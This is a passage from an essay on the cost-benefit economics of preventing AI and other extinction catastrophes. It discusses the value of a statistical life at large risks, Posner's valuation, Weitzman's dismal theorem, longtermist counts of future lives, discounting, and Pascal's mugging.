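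A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* compares AI spending with charities that save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. If lives worldwide are counted, the whole programme saves lives for less than that under constant returns, but only the first $2 billion does under diminishing returns. The post's author replies that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers, who use the official value of an American life.

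The table leaves out the possibility that the programme backfires. If there is a one-in-four chance that it raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it, the expected number of lives saved halves and the cost per life doubles. That doesn't change any of the three verdicts on American lives. With the same one-in-four chance, if backfiring would do three times as much harm as success would do good, the expected number of lives saved is zero.

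## What it is worth to avoid the death of everyone alive

Comparing a programme's cost per life saved with $14.2 million assumes that this figure still applies when everyone could die at once. Economists derived the figure from risks of around 1 in 10,000 that people face separately. It could be wrong for an AI catastrophe because the risk to each person is much larger, or because everyone faces the risk together.

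### Why the price works only for small risks

Suppose someone has $2 million, counting savings and all future earnings, and their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. They would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. If the same rate applied to larger risks, they would pay $10 million to escape certain death, which is five times everything they have.

A better estimate uses the assumption from the example of two catastrophes, that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone with twice as much money. For this person, the share of wealth they would give up to remove a risk p is then

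5p / (1 + 5p)

| Risk removed | Payment if the price stayed the same | Payment in this model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,950 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $667,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $1.4 million |
| Certain death | $10 million | $1.7 million |

*The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of Richard Posner's book on catastrophes, cites earlier work with a similar result. In that work, the value of a life is practically constant for risks below about 1 in 1,000 and changes only above that. The VSL therefore suits the 0.1-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley claim for their package. It is slightly too high for Jones's 1% risk, and far too high for someone who puts the risk at 50% and wants to value eliminating it.

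On the other hand, people who will probably die soon have less use for their money, so they will pay more for a small improvement in their chances. In this model, someone with a 50% risk of death would pay about twice as much for a tiny reduction in risk as someone who was otherwise safe.

A whole country can afford less than these figures suggest, because it can't easily spend its future earnings now. At $10 million a life, lowering every American's risk of death by 10 percentage points would be worth 11 years of GDP.

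### Posner's $50,000 a life

Posner thought the usual price was too high for very small risks as well. One of his examples was a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. A few physicists had asked whether it could create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres across. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, based on $50,000 a life.

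Posner valued each life at $50,000. The world then had 6 billion people, so the total for everyone alive was $300 trillion. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop a particle accelerator, he doubled that to $600 trillion as a "crude adjustment" for future lives.

He got to $50,000 by dividing the usual value of a life, a few million dollars, by about 100 for any risk below 1 in a million. He argued that once a risk is tiny, people's willingness to pay to avoid it falls faster than the risk itself, and may reach zero. The Harvard Crimson described this as fairly intuitive, since nobody keeps paying more for a slightly better seat belt, but reported that the philosopher Peter Singer had called the argument "bizarre".

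Parson finds none of Posner's reasons persuasive. People ignore some tiny risks, but they overestimate others that they dread or can't control. The value of a life does change at high risks, but that is because people's wealth is limited, which doesn't matter when the payment would be a few dollars. *The Black Hole Case* adds that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was. If people misjudge tiny risks, a cost-benefit analysis should correct the mistake.

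Under Posner's rule, the death of everyone also has a lower cost, $600 trillion, than some smaller disasters. He put the cost of an asteroid impact that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, because he considered it likely enough to use $2 million a life. In a talk that Reason magazine reported, he put the cost of a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. The cutoff is also arbitrary, because the value of a life depends on the period the analyst chooses. A risk of 1 in 2 million a year is below the cutoff, but over a decade it becomes 1 in 200,000, which is above it.

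Whether the accelerator was worth running depends on the value placed on human lives. Posner estimated its research benefits at $2.1 billion and its cost at $1.7 billion, and put the chance of disaster over ten years at 1 in a million. Extinction would cost $500 trillion after discounting, so the risk carried an expected cost of $500 million and the project lost $100 million overall. *The Black Hole Case* raises the benefits to $3 billion, lowers the value of a life to $35,000, and arrives at a gain of $1.1 billion. This version omits the doubling for future lives, and correcting that reduces the gain to about $950 million. But at $5 million a life and 6 billion lives, the risk alone would cost $30 billion. The article concludes that cost-benefit analysis is of little help here.

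That conclusion is right about the accelerator, where the benefits and costs were close, but the case for a $10 billion AI programme depends less on the value placed on a life. Even at $50,000 a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $400 trillion, so the programme would break even if it lowered the risk by 1 in 40,000. Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption implies exactly that reduction for each $10 billion. If only American lives count, the programme would have to lower the risk by 1 in 1,700 to break even, which is much harder. But Posner would have used a higher value per life, because nearly all published estimates of the AI risk are far above 1 in a million.

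### Is extinction worse than the sum of the deaths?

Multiplying the value of one life by the population assumes that killing everyone is exactly as bad as killing the same number of people separately. Chevalier points out that Jones needs this assumption, which other economists have also made but which may not match what societies are willing to pay.

Suppose a world of 8 billion people faces two threats. One kills 1,000 people each year, chosen at random. The other has a 1-in-8-million chance each year of killing everyone. Both give each person the same yearly risk of death, so anyone who cares only about their own survival should pay the same to remove either.

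We have good reasons to care more about extinction, even without counting people not yet born. Most people have children, friends or work that they want to outlast them. Most of this survives an ordinary death, but extinction destroys all of it at once. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that humanity continues only because people die at different times, and that extinction would also destroy our history and heritage. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes the related argument that lives are valuable largely because they are part of a continuing human history. Leigh also said in his lecture for the Australian Treasury that only extinction rules out recovery.

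*The Paradox of Doom* also shows that the risk of one's own death and the risk of extinction can affect behaviour differently. In its economic model, the risk of dying makes people more impatient, but having children can offset some of this, because the children may live to benefit from what their parents save. Nothing offsets the effect of extinction risk, since extinction would kill the children too. People who take extinction seriously may therefore value the future less and invest less in it, including in preventing extinction.

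The main reason to think extinction less bad is that nobody would be left to grieve. *The Black Hole Case* takes this argument to its extreme using American law, which generally compensates the family for a wrongful death and gives nothing for the death itself. By that logic, destroying the Earth instantly would cost nothing. This is a good reason not to measure the loss by what courts award, but the absence of mourners doesn't change the value of a statistical life (VSL) much. The VSL mainly reflects what people pay for their own safety, and the grief of others is mostly an additional loss that analysts leave out anyway.

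Surveys suggest that most people judge these disasters mainly by the number of deaths. In 2019, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants thought extinction was the worst, but most saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying than between 80% dying and everyone dying.

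Adding up deaths gives the same answer, since the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Someone who thinks the second difference is bigger must consider the end of humanity itself at least as bad as another 4.8 billion deaths. More participants judged the second difference bigger when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences, or asked about an animal species instead of humans. But the participants ranked outcomes and didn't say what they would pay, so we can't derive a price from their answers.

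The dispute hardly matters for a small programme. If extinction is twice as bad as the sum of the deaths, the break-even point for $10 billion of AI work moves from 1 in 65,000 to 1 in 130,000. If it is half as bad, the break-even point is about 1 in 32,000. But a factor of two could decide whether a budget as large as Jones's is worth spending.

### The dismal theorem

A factor of two is small compared with what the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found when he studied climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he showed that under common assumptions the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. A simplified version works as follows.

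1. Let C be people's consumption in the distant future, with today's level set at 1, and let y be the natural logarithm of C. Suppose that y follows a bell curve with a known average but an unknown variance, which measures how spread out the outcomes are.
2. Researchers have to estimate the variance from limited evidence. Averaging over all the variances it could have turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which has fat tails. With roughly five observations, the chance of an outcome five standard deviations below average is about 1 in 490. With a known variance it is 1 in 3.5 million.
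3. The poorer people are, the more an extra dollar helps them. If its value falls to a quarter when consumption doubles, it is proportional to 1/C². An extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of today's consumption, and a million times as much to people with a thousandth.
4. Since 1/C² equals e^(−2y), the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is

   ∫ e^(−2y) f(y) dy

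   where f(y) is the probability density of y.
5. Going from a thousandth of today's consumption to a millionth doubles the distance on the logarithmic scale. In the fat tail, that makes an outcome at least this bad about 32 times less likely, but an extra dollar becomes a million times more valuable. The same thing happens each time the distance doubles, so the integral is infinite.

If the variance is known, the probability eventually falls faster than the value of a dollar rises, so the integral is finite. When the variance is unknown, more evidence makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of evidence makes the integral finite. Taken literally, the theorem means that society should give up almost all its present consumption to have slightly more in the future.

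The Yale economist William Nordhaus illustrates the dismal theorem with building codes. Suppose planners want to decide how far houses must be from a fault line. They first consider earthquakes that happen once a century, and then rarer and rarer ones. Normally the required distance levels off. If the theorem applies, the distance goes from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, and never stops growing.

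### How Nordhaus and Pindyck replied

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) accepts that extreme events can matter enormously but argues that the dismal theorem holds only under special conditions. He reached the same conclusion in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009).

One of his objections is that a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. Suppose the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, and the loss of wellbeing there is proportional to c^(1−a), where a measures aversion to risk. The expected loss is finite whenever k is greater than a − 2. For example, it is finite if a is 2.5 and k is 1.5, but infinite if a is 3.5 and k is 1. The steps above use a = 2, which makes the expected loss finite for every positive k.

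Nordhaus and Weitzman get different results partly because Nordhaus assumes a fat-tailed distribution for consumption itself, while Weitzman assumes one for the logarithm of consumption, which makes consumption near zero far more likely. Nordhaus also looked at past collapses in consumption and found that their tail was not fat enough to produce an infinite loss. This is useful evidence about economic disasters, but it can't rule out a new kind of disaster.

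His second objection is to the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If deflecting an asteroid cost $10 trillion, a society that believed this would pay no matter how small the chance of an impact, even if it were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Nobody behaves like this, so Nordhaus suggests treating the loss of everything as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on avoiding a death.

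He adds that the theorem does not imply anything about policy. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, then however bad those outcomes are, they should not affect the choice between policies.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, also argued that the value of an extra dollar must have an upper limit. The expected loss is then finite even if the tail is fat. He showed that, with this limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because the fat-tailed distribution may give less probability to moderately bad outcomes. Those outcomes matter more once the losses in the worst cases are capped.

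### A finite answer that depends on the value of survival

Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply. His own paper avoids the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derives it from something like the VSL. If survival is worth v times a person's consumption, and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/C² as before, the minimum is

1 / (1 + v)

A typical VSL makes v about 100, so the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman thinks v for the survival of civilisation could be much higher, and gives 1,000 as an example. The table shows why the size of v matters. It assumes a 1-in-100,000 chance that consumption falls to the first minimum, and uses the fat tail from the steps above to find the chances for the other minimums. The last column multiplies each chance by the value of an extra dollar at that minimum.

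| Value of survival (v) | Minimum consumption | Value of an extra dollar there | Chance of falling that far | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in 750,000 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 100 million | 1 in 3.2 million | 32 |

An extra dollar is worth 1 to people who consume as much as we do today. So with v at 100, the worst outcomes add a tenth to the case for protecting the future, and with v at 10,000 they outweigh everything else. Weitzman argues that removing the infinity doesn't solve the problem, because the answer now depends on a number that nobody knows. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular form he had given them.

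Weitzman accepts that the dismal theorem's conclusion can be avoided if there is good reason to believe that the total loss is limited. Extinction limits the loss if survival has a finite value and we leave aside fates worse than death. Jones uses a finite value, as do Shulman and Thornley, so their results don't depend on the theorem, and the theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending to prevent an AI catastrophe. But the theorem does mean that anyone who replaces the VSL with a much higher value for civilisation has to defend that number, because it may determine the result.

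### Counting deaths and lost income together

Many disasters cause both lost consumption, which the dismal theorem considers, and deaths, which the VSL is used to value. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2014) developed the method described earlier for comparing several catastrophes that reduce consumption. In 2021 they converted deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption, which extended the method to disasters that kill people.

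According to the first table in this section, each person would give up a third of their wealth to avoid a disaster that would kill one person in ten at random. For them, the disaster is therefore as bad as losing a third of their wealth for certain, so an analyst can compare it with a depression that makes everyone poorer but kills no one.

Martin and Pindyck used VSL estimates to calculate that people would pay 10% or more of their consumption each year to avoid major pandemics altogether. For the United States, that is about $1.9 trillion a year, more than 60 times the yearly cost of the pandemic measures that Shulman and Thornley recommend. They also found that the risk of pandemics makes people willing to pay more to prevent purely economic disasters. An analysis of AI that counts only deaths would leave out the economic damage from a disaster that most people survive.

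### Could the money save more lives elsewhere?

A programme can pass all these tests and still be a poor use of money. Spending $10 billion on AI work that saves lives at $10 million each would save 1,000 people. At the charities' cost of $5,000 a life, the figure used by the commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, the same money would save 2 million people, and with much more certainty.

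To save as many people as the charities, the AI work would have to lower the chance of everyone's death by 1 in 4,000. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that each $10 billion spent on their package would lower it by half that much, and their cautious figure is a tenth. However, the charities probably couldn't spend $10 billion at their present cost per life, because the cheapest opportunities would run out. If the average cost rose to $50,000 a life, the AI work would only have to lower the risk by 1 in 40,000.

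The objection applies much more strongly to donors than to governments. A donor has a fixed sum, can help anyone in the world and usually wants to do as much good as possible, so they need to find the project that does the most good per dollar. Passing the VSL test is little reason to choose a project, because thousands of others pass it too.

A government spends its citizens' money partly to protect them. A $10 billion programme costs each American about $30. For someone with a VSL of $10 million, that is a fair price for lowering their own risk of death by 3 in a million. Bed nets in another country may save far more lives, but they don't lower that taxpayer's own risk. A government can also raise taxes to fund every programme that is worth more to its citizens than it costs, so it doesn't have to choose only the best one.

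This difference has limits. A government with a fixed budget also has to rank its options, and airbags, at $1.2 million per life saved, would rank above a programme that only just passes the test. When governments give foreign aid, they face the same question as a donor.

The commenter still thinks there are strong arguments for investing in AI safety. One is diversification, which is a weak reason on its own. Spreading donations across causes makes it less likely that all of them fail, but it doesn't help more people on average unless each cause has diminishing returns. The commenter also argues that preventing extinction protects future generations too, and this argument could matter far more.

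## Counting future generations

Shulman and Thornley count only Americans who would be alive in the coming decade, and Jones adds at most one future generation. Extinction would also mean that later generations never exist. Longtermists, who see improving the long-run future as a key moral priority, think this loss is most of what is at stake. On their assumptions, lowering the risk of extinction is worth thousands of times more than it is for the present generation alone.

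### How many people there could be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) calculates in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that there would be 10^16 future lives if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, each for a century. If humanity also settled space and computers could run conscious minds, he thinks there could be at least 10^52.

Those figures describe what is possible. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, estimate the expected number of future lives, which is an average weighted by probability. Their main estimate is 10^24, but they also test their argument with 10^18 and 10^14. The smallest is the total if humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives a century. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gets the same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity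 lasts a billion years.

The largest scenarios dominate an average like this. Someone who expects 10 billion lives a century for a million years, but gives a 1% chance to a trillion lives a century for 100 million years, has to raise their estimate a hundredfold. The scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill take from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* go up to 10^45 lives, for digital minds spread across the Milky Way. Anyone who finds it fanatical to let such remote possibilities decide the matter can use 10^14 lives instead.

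Suppose a programme lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. With 10^14 future lives, it saves

10^14 × 1/1,000,000 = 100 million lives

on average. The table gives the same calculation for other estimates.

| Who counts | Number of lives | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, smallest estimate | 10^14 | 100 million |
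| Bostrom, Earth only | 10^16 | 10 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, middle estimate | 10^18 | 1 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, main estimate | 10^24 | 10^18 |

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and assume that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They concede they have no hard evidence for the second number. Under these assumptions, the spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If only people alive today count, it would save an expected 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, and bed nets would save more lives per dollar, at about $4,000 each. If 10^14 future lives also count, it would save an expected billion lives at $1 each, and could be 4,000 times less effective and still match bed nets.

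### Matheny's cost per life-year

Matheny had made a similar calculation for asteroids in 2007. He estimated that a defence system would save life-years for about $2.50 each, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. A $20 billion system would reach that figure if it halved a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction and humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at any time.

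This is far less than the $50,000 that American researchers often accept for a year of healthy life, but Shulman and Thornley object to comparing the two. The $50,000 threshold comes from decisions about the health of living patients. If a government counted future lives and funded every measure that met the threshold, it would spend far more than most citizens would accept. However, in a passage quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), Matheny concluded that the usual values of a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only one generation left.

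Newberry (2021) updated Matheny's work in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, using the $600 million spent on asteroid searches by then. The result depends almost entirely on which future the analyst assumes. If no impact could cause extinction, the searches saved lives for about $31,600 each. If the largest asteroids have a 1% chance of ending humanity and people never leave Earth, the cost is about $18,000 a life. Counting a million years of future people makes little difference because asteroids that large are so rare. But if humanity could spread through the solar system, each dollar saved about 500 million lives.

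### Is it a loss if people never exist?

These figures treat a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the main positions on this question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Leigh summarises them in the lecture that the Australian Treasury published.

On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more total wellbeing, whoever has it, so extinction destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. The best-known difficulty is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose that in one world 10 billion people each have a wellbeing of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. In a second world, 10 trillion people have lives barely worth living, with a wellbeing of 0.2 each, for a total of 2 trillion. The total view implies that the second world is better, which most people find hard to accept. It also implies that creating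 a happy person is good in much the same way as saving one, but few people think that deciding not to have a child is like letting someone die.

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but it doesn't harm those who would have been born later, because they never exist. These views fit ordinary attitudes to having children but run into problems in other cases. A policy that slowly poisons the soil also changes who meets whom, and so who is born. Two centuries later, everyone alive may owe their existence to the policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, yet it still seems bad. Most people also think it wrong to create a child who would only suffer. If a bad life counts against creating someone, it is hard to explain why a good life doesn't count in favor.

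Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value. He points out that citizens want to be good ancestors and that parents dream about their great-great-grandchildren. But these examples show that living people care about the future, not that the missing lives matter in themselves. A person-affecting view can count the loss of that future as a loss to the people who care about it.

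Someone unsure about the total view could give it a small weight. At a weight of 1%, the 100 million future lives in the example count as 1 million, which is still 125 times the 8,000 present lives. Not everyone accepts that moral theories can be averaged like this, and when they are, the theory with the biggest numbers almost always determines the result.

As Southan (2022) explains, Greaves and MacAskill also have an argument about how well future people live, with their number roughly fixed. For example, a dictator might use AI to take control of the world permanently, and trillions of people who could have lived well might then live badly. A strict person-affecting view has difficulty even with this case, because the people born under the dictatorship would be different from those who would have been born without it.

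### What discounting does to future lives

An analyst who counts future people may still give them less weight the later they live. Leigh's lecture gives the example that, discounting at 5% a year, your life is worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. The exact calculation gives about 39 billion lives (1.05^500).

The last column of the table is based on the assumption that 100 million people are born every year for a million years, or 10^14 people in total. It converts those future lives into an equivalent number of lives today.

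| Discount rate | Lives in 500 years equal to one today | Value of the whole future, in lives today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100 trillion |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 100 billion |
| 1% | 145 | 10 billion |
| 3% | 2.6 million | 3.3 billion |
| 5% | 39 billion | 2 billion |

At a discount rate of 5% a year, all the people yet to be born count for less in total than the 8 billion now alive. At 0.1% a year, they count for about 12 times as much as the people now alive.

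The right discount rate for future lives depends on the reason for discounting. One reason is economic growth. If incomes grow by 2% a year and an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, the dollar's value falls by about 4% a year. This is a good reason to discount money but not lives, because a life isn't worth less when the person living it is richer. An analyst who expresses future lives in dollars should also raise the dollar value of a life as incomes rise.

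Another reason to discount the future is impatience, which adds 1% a year and brings the rate in this example to 5%. People prefer to have good things sooner, and a government may want to respect that when it plans for its own citizens. But it is much harder to see why someone's death should matter less because it happens later. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, lists Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Parfit among those who have defended giving equal weight to people at different times.

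The remaining reason for discounting is that humanity may not survive, so some future people may never exist to benefit. This applies to lives as much as to money. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity a 61% chance of lasting 500 years. At that rate, the longtermist argument remains strong if extinction is the only reason for discounting lives, but it loses most of its force if the yearly chance of extinction is 1% or more.

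### The paradox of doom

Discounting for extinction has an awkward consequence, which the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner examine in *The Paradox of Doom*. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying in the ordinary way, M the yearly chance of extinction and b the birth rate. Someone who cares only about themselves multiplies the value of next year's consumption by

(1 − M)(1 − m)

so both risks make them equally impatient. Someone who cares just as much about their descendants multiplies it by

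(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1. The remaining factor is 1 − M, so only the risk of extinction makes them impatient.

If such a person thinks the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%, a benefit that arrives in 50 years keeps 95% of its value. If they come to believe that the chance is 1%, it keeps only 61%. They then have less reason to invest in anything that takes decades to bring benefits, including protection against extinction, even though the danger now seems greater. Growiec and Prettner think this helps to explain why societies invest so little in preventing catastrophes.

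Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe that a measure will lower the risk, they can approve it and become more patient at the same time. I think this exception covers much of the case for AI safety spending, because its purpose is to lower the risk. The paradox better explains reluctance to fund slow research with doubtful prospects. It also matters less if the danger is close, since even a 1% yearly chance of extinction takes only about 10% off the value of a benefit ten years away. The result comes from a theoretical model, and Growiec and Prettner don't test whether people behave this way.

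### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against longtermism on the grounds that surviving this century is worth much less if humanity is likely to die out in the next few.

Take Ord's estimate of a 1-in-6 existential risk this century. Suppose for simplicity that all of it is extinction risk, and that every later century is just as dangerous. If r is the risk per century, a humanity that survives this one will on average complete

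(1 − r)/r = (5/6)/(1/6) = 5

more centuries. At 10 billion lives a century, that is 50 billion future people instead of 100 trillion. Lowering this century's risk by one in a million then saves 50,000 future lives on average, not 100 million.

If the risk is r in every century, removing all of this century's risk would add only r × (1 − r)/r = 1 − r centuries, which is less than one century however high the risk is. So claiming that the danger is enormous doesn't strengthen the longtermist argument unless the danger also falls later.

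| Extinction risk in each later century | Further centuries completed, on average | Future lives saved by a one-in-a-million reduction now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 5 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 990,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10,000 | 100 million |

The smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates therefore corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. Longtermists often argue that the present is unusually dangerous, and that the risk will fall once people learn to manage powerful technologies or settle other planets. They don't need to be confident of this, because even a 1% chance that the later risk falls to 1 in 10,000 adds 1 million lives to the average. Wilkinson finds the philosopher Richard Chappell's 2023 reply to Thorstad persuasive.

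Thorstad's objection is still serious, because it can reduce the estimated value of the future by a factor of 2,000 even if future people matter. But the same reduction in risk would save 8,000 present lives even if the objection is correct.

### The overshoot objection

If the longtermist argument works, it may justify spending far too much. At $14.2 million a life, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth $1.4 quadrillion, or about 46 years of US GDP, if we count the 100 million future lives in the example. The same reduction is worth $4.8 billion if we count only Americans alive today.

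Counting future generations can justify impossibly large spending even when each life is given a low value. RealClearScience describes a calculation by the journalist Bryan Walsh that values all present and future lives at Posner's $50,000 each. It would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the world economy. That sum implies a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000. Chevalier's lower estimate of 1 in 700,000 would still justify more than $200 trillion a year.

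Shulman and Thornley argue that a government acting on this reasoning would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley conclude that no democracy could keep to the policy, because voters would remove the government.

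Supporters of longtermism don't have to go that far. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that their claim would still hold if the world already spent 10% of GDP on protecting the long-run future. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view. Roughly, they show that some spending on the far future is very valuable now, but not that further spending would still be very valuable after heavy investment.

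Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund every measure that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever else citizens will pay for out of altruism. Their main example of an altruistic measure is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few people now alive, so they fail the ordinary test. But if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each to protect the long-run future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The US Justice Department set a precedent in its work on disability rules, when it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

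Longtermists could increase that sum by persuading people, but opinions on this question change easily and may change back. In the survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 23% of participants initially judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted participants to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when participants had to suppose that future lives would be much better than today's.

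Shulman and Thornley believe their policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because the best measures, such as AI safety research, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further spending would achieve less and less. This is plausible while budgets are small, but they don't estimate how much risk the extra spending would remove.

### Ord's reply and Thornley's answer

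Ord argues that longtermism doesn't require unlimited sacrifice. People can believe that everyone matters equally whenever they live without accepting such a demand, just as they can believe that everyone matters equally wherever they are born. A moral theory can limit what a government may demand of its citizens. People can also have reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on counting future lives, such as not wanting to be the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000 generations. Ord's own proposals are modest. He would raise global spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, and perhaps eventually to 1% of world output.

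Thornley replies that the objection applies only to the argument that multiplies a huge expected population by the value of each life. He accepts that other longtermist arguments don't justify too much spending, but says a government can't use them to work out how much a measure must reduce the risk, per $1 billion, to be worth funding. I think he is right about this. Ord's 1% is a reasonable judgment, but it doesn't follow from any of his reasons for caring about the future. Thornley's rule does give a limit, though it would change if longtermists changed how much citizens were willing to pay.

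Thornley and Ord disagree less than this suggests. Thornley would let campaigners appeal to future generations if the measures they want pass his test. Ord agrees that proposals have to be politically feasible, but he thinks leaders can sometimes move ahead of public opinion, as they did in ending slavery.

Ord also worries that a case based only on living citizens is too weak outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth of the population and, by his estimate, values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure, so it would gain only a twenty-fifth as much from the same reduction in risk. Even on the inputs that give the United States $20 of benefits for every dollar spent, Britain would get 80 cents if it paid for the whole package alone. On the same inputs, the $10 billion AI programme would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 6,400 to be worth its cost to Britain,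 compared with 1 in 160,000 for the United States. Ord adds that agreements to share the cost are notoriously hard to reach. Without one, a smaller country might have to count benefits to people abroad or people not yet born to justify the full programme.

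## Very small probabilities of very large losses

Under cautious assumptions, the $10 billion AI programme repays its cost if it lowers the risk of catastrophe over the decade by 1 in 65,000. Many people distrust a decision that depends on such a small number, even when the arithmetic is sound. Part of this distrust comes from confusing three different probabilities. The rest comes from an unsolved problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty.

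### Three probabilities

The probability of a catastrophe, the amount by which a policy lowers it, and the effect of one more dollar are three different quantities. If we spread Ord's 10% estimate evenly over the century, the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade is about 1%. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious rate, a $10 billion programme lowers that chance by 1 in 40,000, so each dollar lowers it by 1 in 400 trillion.

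Road safety and elections follow the same pattern. The table assumes that a driver makes 50,000 trips over a lifetime, and that always wearing a seatbelt halves the driver's lifetime chance of dying in a crash from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. For elections, it assumes a close race in which each vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding the result.

| | Probability of the outcome | Change from the whole effort | Change from one more unit |
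|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe this decade | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40,000, from $10 billion | 1 in 400 trillion, from $1 |
| Death in a car crash | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100, from always wearing a seatbelt | 1 in 5 million, from one trip |
| Victory for a candidate | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100, from 100,000 extra votes | 1 in 10 million, from one vote |

The figures in the last column are tiny because they show how much safety a single dollar buys. If returns are constant, that dollar saves American lives at the same cost as the whole programme, about $2.2 million each.

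According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, everyday examples like these prove less than Greaves and MacAskill think. Wearing a seatbelt is sensible, but it doesn't follow that people should make any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit. The lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, and a driver who buckles up may be keeping to a habit that reduces that lifetime risk. If so, the middle column matters most, and the AI programme's 1 in 40,000 is far smaller than the other two figures there. That is not unusually small for a government policy, though. Airbags save about 5,000 Americans a year, which lowers each American's yearly risk of death by 1 in 68,000.

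### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described a problem for anyone who always multiplies value by probability. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless the victim hands over five dollars. Repeated carets are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

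The threat is extremely unlikely, but not unlikely enough to offset the number of victims. In one formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. If adding an arrow to the number of victims takes 10 bits, the probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write out. If value can grow faster than probability shrinks, some promise or threat will outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is.

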